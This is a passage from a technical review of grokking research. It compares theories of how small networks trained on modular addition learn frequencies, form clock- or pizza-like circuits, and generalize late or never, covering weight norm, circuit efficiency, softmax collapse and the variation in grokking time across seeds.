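| 11 (all) | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

These networks have no embedding to enlarge when they add a frequency. In a network with an embedding, each frequency also needs its own circle in the shared embedding table. Four frequencies already give a low loss, so the further reduction from adding more may not justify larger embeddings.

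### Learning frequencies one after another

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe training from very small weights as a series of rounds. At first all neurons are dormant, meaning that their weights are too small to affect the output. Each round has two steps:

1. Every dormant neuron turns toward the direction in which it would do most to reduce the remaining error. This continues until one neuron becomes large enough to affect the output.
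2. All the active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling.

The loss therefore has long flat stretches separated by sudden drops. A neuron's starting size affects when it grows. For a quadratic neuron, halving the starting size roughly doubles the time before this growth, in agreement with the growth equations.

For modular addition with a quadratic activation, the method predicts that networks first learn the frequencies that are strongest in the input encoding. If the encoding varied strongly at frequency 3 and weakly at frequency 7, networks would learn 3 before 7 whatever the random seed. One-hot encoding makes all frequencies equally strong, so the starting weights can decide the order.

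Unlike He and colleagues' equations, this account lets neurons influence one another. Once the network has learned a frequency, little error remains there, so the dormant neurons learn other frequencies. Kunin and colleagues prove that their approximation becomes exact as the starting weights approach zero, but their proof covers only a much simpler kind of network and leaves the general case open.

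He and colleagues also cite a 2025 framework by Yuandong Tian (not the Tian of the train-test split experiments) that includes both kinds of behaviour. After a lazy learning stage, which leaves the hidden features almost unchanged, neurons learn features independently and then interact. In 2024, Yuandong Tian had studied the limit of infinitely many neurons, where the combined strength of each frequency approaches the same value, so the seed does not affect the set of frequencies.

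### What each theory predicts across seeds

| Theory | Frequencies in the finished network | What the seed can change |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | all if wide, a random selection if narrow | each neuron's frequency and phase |
| Morwani and colleagues | all | phases, and which neurons have which frequency |
| Gromov | all, by construction | phases |
| Kunin and colleagues | strongest in the encoding first | which neuron learns a frequency, and the order of equally strong ones |

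For wide one-hot networks with one hidden layer, the theories largely agree that the set of frequencies hardly depends on the seed, and experiments support this. But most of the variation described in earlier sections comes from networks with trainable embeddings, which none of these results covers.

In the survey of 100,000 perceptrons trained on arithmetic modulo 91, frequencies were spread evenly over all seeds, as one would expect if random starting weights determine which ones a network learns. But some frequencies were less likely to occur together, which would not happen if each were learned independently. Learned frequencies might cause this pattern by changing the remaining error, though nobody has derived it from that account.

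### Clock or pizza

These theories are about frequencies, but their formulas also show when a network without attention should have clock-like or pizza-like logits. Suppose many neurons share one frequency, and each has an output phase of φ_a + φ_b. Squaring a neuron's input and multiplying by its output wave gives several terms. If the sums φ_a + φ_b are spread evenly around the circle, only three can survive:

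$$\tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2a-c)+\varphi_a-\varphi_b)+\tfrac14\cos(w(2b-c)+\varphi_b-\varphi_a).$$

If the network adds the inputs before the neurons, as in He and colleagues' design, φ_a and φ_b are equal. The three terms then combine into

$$\cos^2\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

which is the pizza formula with a square in place of the absolute value. If a and b have separate weights, the differences φ_a − φ_b can also be spread evenly. The last two terms then cancel across neurons and leave the clock formula. For ReLU, the same argument gives the exact pizza formula in the first case and the clock formula in the second.

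For 3 + 8 modulo 23, with all 11 frequencies equally strong, the logits are, up to a common scale:

| Answer | Equal phases | Evenly spread differences |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (right) | 10.5 | 11 |
| 6 and 16 (twice each input) | 4.75 | −0.5 |
| all others | −1 | −0.5 |

Both networks give the right answer, but the one with equal phases has two false peaks, at 2 × 3 and 2 × 8. He et al. call its output a flawed indicator function. Morwani et al.'s theorem rules out such peaks for networks with separate input weights, because in their best network every pair of inputs has the same margin and all wrong answers score equally.

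So a network can have clock-like logits without multiplying its inputs through attention. This may explain why Zhong and colleagues' concatenating perceptrons, which have separate weights for a and b, were less pizza-like than those that add the embeddings. The seed can't change the result if the design forces the phases to be equal, but if the phases are free, a narrow network may cover the possible phase differences unevenly, and the seed could then move its logits partway from clock to pizza.

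Transformers are harder to explain because none of these theories includes attention. The theories don't predict the attention rate at which the clock algorithm replaces the pizza algorithm, why that rate rises with width, or why networks with ordinary attention and identical settings differ so much from seed to seed.

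## Theory of why generalization is delayed or never comes

Most theories of frequency competition assume training on the complete addition table, where there is no delay in generalization to explain. A theory of grokking also has to explain why a network keeps changing after it fits its training pairs, and why that change is slow or stops before the network generalizes.

### Two solutions with different costs

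One explanation is that memorizing takes larger weights than computing the sum. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, point out that a network with perfect training accuracy can still lower its loss by making its logits larger. This usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights, and training gradually shifts weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one.

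In this theory, generalization is delayed if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one not, and let training adjust the strength of each. The simulation grokked when the general table was more efficient and slower to learn. There was no delay when both tables learned at the same speed, and the general table never took over when it was less efficient. But the researchers set the learning speeds by hand, so the simulation doesn't explain why general circuits are slow to learn.

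Efficiency depends on the size of the training set, because memorizing each additional pair requires more squared weight, while the amount the general rule requires stays the same. In an invented example, memorizing requires 0.5 units of squared weight per training pair, and an equally confident general circuit requires 900 units in total.

| Training pairs | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the rule | Cheaper solution |
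|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 900 | memorizing |
| 1,800 | 900 | 900 | neither |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 900 | the rule |

The critical dataset size is 1,800 pairs. Below it, weight decay favours memorizing and the network should never grok. Doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty on both the memorizing and the generalizing solution, so it should leave the critical size unchanged.

The best test of this account is a new prediction that a grokked network should forget the rule if training continues on too small a subset of its old data, even though the rule still fits every training pair. Varma and colleagues trained transformers on the whole addition table for p = 113 and then continued training on small subsets. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100 percent to almost zero, an effect they call ungrokking. This threshold was the same for every weight decay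 they tried.

The account includes no formula for the grokking time. Under it, weaker weight decay should slow the shift, but Varma and colleagues list the steep rise in grokking time on small training sets as unexplained. They trained ten seeds at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six of the 200 runs ended at partial accuracy, and many others remained at partial accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

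### The size of the weights

*Omnigrok* (2022), by Ziming Liu and colleagues, attributes the delay to the norm of the weights. If the norm is below some value w_c, the network can't fit its training pairs. If it is far above w_c, the network can fit them in many ways that don't generalize. The good solutions lie in between, near w_c. A network that starts with large weights therefore memorizes quickly and generalizes only after weight decay has shrunk it. If weight decay acted alone, this would take

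$$T\approx\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}$$

steps, where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and w₀ the norm after memorization. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, shrinking from 100 to 55 takes about 600 steps, and halving the weight decay doubles that. In practice the gradient pushes back, so it takes longer. Under this account, a network that memorizes at a large norm never generalizes if nothing shrinks its weights, and it can't even fit the training pairs if weight decay holds the norm below w_c.

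*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* derives a similar formula and tests its dependence on the learning rate. The formula predicts that grokking takes 20 times as long when the learning rate is cut to a twentieth. In the experiment, the mean time to grok rose from 840 to 100,350 steps, a factor of 119, which is about six times the predicted increase. One of the five seeds at the lowest rate did not grok.

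*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports a more direct test. Perceptrons trained on addition modulo 59 normally grokked when their norm had fallen to about 54.6. The researchers then repeated the training but, after memorization, rescaled the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen level. They used 16 seeds per level:

| Norm, relative to 54.6 | Median grokking time (steps) |
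|---|---|
| 85% | 1,492 |
| 100% | 4,077 |
| 115% | 13,426 |
| 130% | 27,925 |

Networks grokked at all four levels, so generalization doesn't require one particular weight norm. But between 85 and 115 percent, every additional ten percentage points roughly doubled the time to grok. The norm had to stay at the new level to have this effect. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely changed the time by no more than about 15 percent. Holding the norm also had only a weak effect in a transformer with layer normalization, which cancels most changes in weight size.

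*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal role of the norm unclear and favours an explanation based on the effective learning rate, the size of each step relative to the weights. The experiment with fixed norms suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Raising the norm from 85 to 130 percent made each step about a third smaller relative to the weights, but grokking took 19 times as long. Cutting the learning rate to an eighth of its value made grokking take only 1.7 to 3.2 times as long.

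Shrinking the total may also matter less than which weights shrink. He and colleagues trained a perceptron on 75 percent of the addition table modulo 23, with a weight decay of 2, and describe three stages:

1. The network memorizes. All frequencies in a neuron grow, at different speeds, and the result fits the training pairs but is cluttered with unneeded frequencies.
2. The strongest frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay removes the others. The loss on unseen pairs falls sharply.
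3. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates, and accuracy on unseen pairs slowly approaches 100 percent.

The norm is still growing in the second stage, so a large part of the improvement comes before the shrinkage on which *Omnigrok*'s explanation depends. He and his colleagues gave no formula for how long the stages last and did not intervene in them. Their example is also a mild case of grokking, because the network adds its inputs, so their order doesn't matter, and only about 37 of the 529 pairs are missing from the training set in both orders.

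### Old features first, new ones later

A network can fit its training pairs without learning anything about addition. If its weights barely move, its neurons keep responding almost as they did at the start, and training only finds a good way of combining these random features. Theorists call this lazy training. In rich training, the features themselves change. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that grokking occurs when a network starts lazy and becomes rich late. They give three conditions for a delay:

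- the starting features suit the task badly;
- the training set is large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that it does so immediately;
- training starts in the lazy regime.

Under this account, lazier starts should cause longer delays, and a network that starts in the rich regime should have no delay. This is easy to test because shrinking the starting weights or the network's output makes training richer. *Position* (2025) discusses experiments in which these changes removed the delay in several settings. But in modular addition, Xu and colleagues still found a delay at their best starting scale, so a lazy start can't be the only cause.

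Two papers analyze the late shift mathematically. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that grokking occurs in several settings with large starting weights and small weight decay. Early training leads to an overfitted solution, and weight decay later corrects it. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a second phase in which the weights slowly shrink while the network continues to fit the training data. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the weight decay. Weight decay drives the shift in both analyses, but Kumar and colleagues' account does not require weight decay.

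### When the softmax stops learning

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that some networks fail to grok because of rounding. The softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Programs first subtract the largest logit from all of them, so when the right answer has the largest logit, it contributes 1 to the total. A wrong answer whose logit is 17 lower contributes e⁻¹⁷, about 0.00000004. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding this to 1 gives exactly 1. Once this happens for every wrong answer to a training pair, the loss on that pair is zero and the right answer's logit no longer produces a gradient. If it happens on most training pairs, learning stops. The researchers call this softmax collapse.

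Networks reach collapse because scaling up all the logits by the same factor lowers the loss without changing any answer. After a network has fitted its training pairs, its gradient points mostly in this direction. That slows useful learning, which would explain the delay. The growing logits eventually cause collapse, which would explain why some runs never generalize. Weight decay helps because it pulls the weights in the opposite direction.

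Prieto and colleagues tested the two parts separately, in networks without weight decay. Replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly prevented collapse, and perceptrons that had stayed at chance accuracy on addition modulo 113 then grokked. Removing the part of the gradient that points along the weights also prevented the delay. A transformer trained this way on subtraction reached 100 percent accuracy on unseen pairs within 400 steps.

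These are strong tests because each changes one step in the proposed causal chain. The account has no formula for the grokking time, but it predicts that networks trained on less data collapse sooner because small training sets are easier to fit, and Prieto and colleagues observed this. It doesn't cover networks trained with squared error, where making the logits ever larger raises the loss. Shallow networks trained this way can grok without weight decay, but deeper ones did not generalize in the same settings, so something other than this collapse must have stopped them.

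### A model with a formula for the delay

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a problem simple enough to solve. Each example has a label of 1 or −1, one feature equal to the label times a small number ε, and d features of pure noise. In a training set of n examples, some of the noise matches the labels by chance, so the model can fit most of the set using noise alone.

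The noise weights adjust quickly. The useful feature passes through two weights, u and v, so its contribution θ = εuv grows in proportion to its own size and starts slowly. If d is smaller than n, the time to reach a target accuracy is approximately

$$T\approx\frac{1}{2\varepsilon(1-d/n)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\ln\frac{(1-\theta_0-\beta)\,\delta}{\theta_0\,(1-\beta-\delta)},\qquad \beta=\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon(1-d/n)}.$$

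Here θ₀ is the starting contribution, λ the weight decay, and δ the contribution needed to outweigh the noise. For 95 percent accuracy with n = 400 and d = 360, δ is 0.83. The table starts from ε = 0.01, θ₀ = 0.001 and no weight decay, and changes one value at a time.

| Change | Time to reach 95 percent |
|---|---|
| none | 4,250 |
| θ₀ ten times as large | 3,100 |
| ε twice as large | 2,130 |
| 800 examples instead of 400 | 660 |
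| weight decay of 0.0001 | 5,170 |
| weight decay of 0.001 | never |

Sample size has by far the largest effect here because 360 noise features can almost fit 400 labels but not 800. When noise features outnumber examples, the model never generalizes. The formula agreed well with Gning and Dohmatob's simulations.

The model proves that generalization can be delayed without weight decay, but it is a poor guide to what weight decay does in modular addition. In the model, weight decay only lengthens the delay, while in Manir and Rupa's perceptrons, moderate increases shortened it. One likely reason is that the model's data already contains the useful feature, so weight decay has no circuit to clean up and mainly slows the growth of the useful weights.

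### Races, regions and barriers

Song and Ye compare the speeds of memorization and generalization. To time memorization alone, they trained transformers on random answers, which follow no rule. The number of epochs was close to

$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx 12.1\,e^{11.1f},$$

where f is the amount of information in the training answers divided by the amount the network can store, about 0.785 bits per parameter. Half the division table modulo 113 contains about 43,300 bits. A network with 200,000 parameters would memorize that much in about 260 epochs and one with 400,000 in about 56, which is 4.6 times as fast. Generalization only becomes about twice as fast, so in larger networks memorization wins the race and a delay appears.

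The extrapolated curves do not cross for moduli above about 168, so no network size should grok consistently at those moduli. None did at 197 or 199. For smaller moduli, the crossing point tracked the size at which consistent grokking began, but with a systematic offset.

Tian and colleagues describe grokking geometrically, with one region of weight settings that fit the training pairs and another of settings that fit the unseen pairs. A network groks if it enters the training region first and reaches the overlap later. If the regions coincide, there can be no delay. This picture is useful, but it doesn't predict when a network will grok, and saying that the regions differ is close to saying that a network can memorize.

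Their main test, in which keeping a + b and b + a together prevented grokking, shows that the number of training pairs alone doesn't predict grokking. Varma and colleagues' account is still compatible with this result, because the mirrored half of the table leaves less to memorize. It covers only half of the distinct sums, counting a + b and b + a as one, while a random half covers about three quarters. Mirror pairs also aren't always necessary for grokking. Minegishi and colleagues' networks grokked on a table that contained each pair in only one order, although those networks had the symmetry built in.

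Other accounts treat the plateau as hard to leave. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes it as a saddle, a nearly flat point from which the loss falls in only a few directions. Networks took 8,900 steps to escape at a weight decay of 1.0 and 147,167 steps at 0.1. None of the three runs without weight decay escaped, but they lasted only 50,000 steps, which would have been too short to escape even at 0.1.

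*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead attributes the delay to a barrier that the network crosses with help from the random noise of small training batches. The logarithm of the time this takes is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. Full-batch training, which has no such noise, also produces grokking, so this can't be the general explanation.

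### Where the accounts conflict

Theories that explain grokking by weight decay have the most trouble with runs that grok without it, such as Power and colleagues' most famous run. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete here, and suggest that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does. The problem is more serious for *Omnigrok*. The weight norm rose throughout Prieto and colleagues' successful runs with the modified softmax, so generalization does not require a falling norm. Softmax collapse best explains why some runs without weight decay generalize and others do not, since a run can generalize if it gets far enough before its gradients vanish.

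With too much weight decay, Manir and Rupa's perceptrons didn't even fit their training pairs. *Omnigrok* predicts this, because too much weight decay pushes the weight norm below w_c. Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, so it can't explain the failure, and neither can softmax collapse. Gning and Dohmatob's model fails differently, fitting most of the training set but never reaching the target accuracy on new examples.

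Minegishi and colleagues found that grokked tickets generalize sooner than dense networks with the same starting norm, so a small starting norm isn't enough for early generalization. This doesn't rule out the norm account, because they matched the norms only at the start. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, networks that started with a low norm soon drifted back to their usual norm and grokked at the usual time, and the dense networks may have done the same. The tickets also fit the accounts of Varma and Kumar, because the mask provides part of the general circuit that the network would otherwise learn slowly.

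### Which accounts can tell seeds apart

At fixed settings, the weight norm explains very little of the difference in grokking time between seeds. In a network with 50,000 Gaussian starting weights, the norm varies by only about 0.3 percent between seeds. Even a lasting difference of 2 percent would change the grokking time by about 16 percent, according to the exponential fit in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. The shift from lazy to rich training also explains little, since the starting features of very wide networks, taken together, are almost the same for every seed. Song and Ye's curves are averages over seeds, so they don't show how seeds differ, and softmax collapse doesn't explain why one seed should collapse before another.

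Varma and colleagues' account allows for differences between seeds. They found that the efficiency of both kinds of circuit varied considerably, and they suspect that some combinations of frequencies are more efficient than others. In the invented example, a seed whose general circuit needs 1,000 units instead of 900 has a critical size of 2,000 pairs. With 1,900 training pairs, that seed would never grok, but the one that needs 900 would. The account therefore predicts large differences between seeds near the critical size and smaller differences well above it, in line with the measured grok-rates.

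*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) relates each run's grokking time to its starting embedding. Let α be the embedding's alignment with the directions that the finished solution will use. If α grows at the rate γα^(1+q), so that a head start compounds, and grokking follows a fixed time after α reaches a threshold, then

$$T=C\,\alpha_0^{-q}+t_0,$$

where α₀ is the starting alignment and C and t₀ are constants. With q = 1, a seed with 25 percent more alignment has a first term that is a fifth smaller. The same growth law appears in He and colleagues' equations for a well-aligned frequency, but here it is an assumption about the whole embedding.

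### Derived distributions of grokking times

A theory of how random seeds affect grokking should predict the distribution of grokking times. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) derives this distribution for two simple problems, along with the probability that a run generalizes at all.

In the first, one class lies above ε on a line and the other below −ε. The model learns only a threshold, which starts too high and moves towards the average of the training points. It classifies every new point correctly if that average falls inside the gap between the classes. With two training points per class, exponentially distributed beyond the gap, and no weight penalty, the probability of this is

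$$1-(1+2\varepsilon)\,e^{-4\varepsilon},$$

which is 64 percent for ε = 0.4 and 8 percent for ε = 0.04.

The delay lasts from the moment the threshold passes the nearest training point until it enters the gap, and it does not depend on the starting threshold. Suppose ε = 0.4 and the nearest point is at 0.9. If the training average is 0, the delay is ln(0.9/0.4), or 0.8 units of time. If the average is 0.35, the delay is ln(0.55/0.05), or 2.4. If the average is above 0.4, the threshold never enters the gap. A small difference in the training set can therefore determine whether a run generalizes very late or never.

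In the second problem, the classes fill two balls in D dimensions, and the model learns a direction that separates them. With very many training examples, the starting weights are the only source of variation. One weight settles quickly and the others slowly. If the slow ones start small enough, the model generalizes during the fast phase, after a delay that depends on the start. All other starts have the same delay. With D = 5 and the centres of the balls two radii from the midpoint, the formula gives about 5 percent of starts a varying delay and 95 percent the same delay, so the distribution of delays is a low hump plus a sharp spike.

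Žunkovič and Ilievski report a qualitatively similar distribution in models that learned one step of a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and its neighbours' states. They don't expect the formula to match real experiments quantitatively.

The accuracy threshold used to define grokking can also split grokking times into two groups. Across 29 seeds, Truong and colleagues found 20 runs that reached 99 percent accuracy on unseen pairs after 2,340 to 4,760 steps, and nine that took 5,700 to 46,880 steps. With a threshold of 95 percent, the two groups merged into one. The nine slow runs had generalized at about the same time as the others, but their accuracy then oscillated and took much longer to reach 99 percent.

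In the standard theory of noise-driven escape over a single barrier, waiting times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The grokking times that Kataria and Truong and colleagues measured at fixed settings usually had standard deviations far below their means, so a single random escape is unlikely to explain them.
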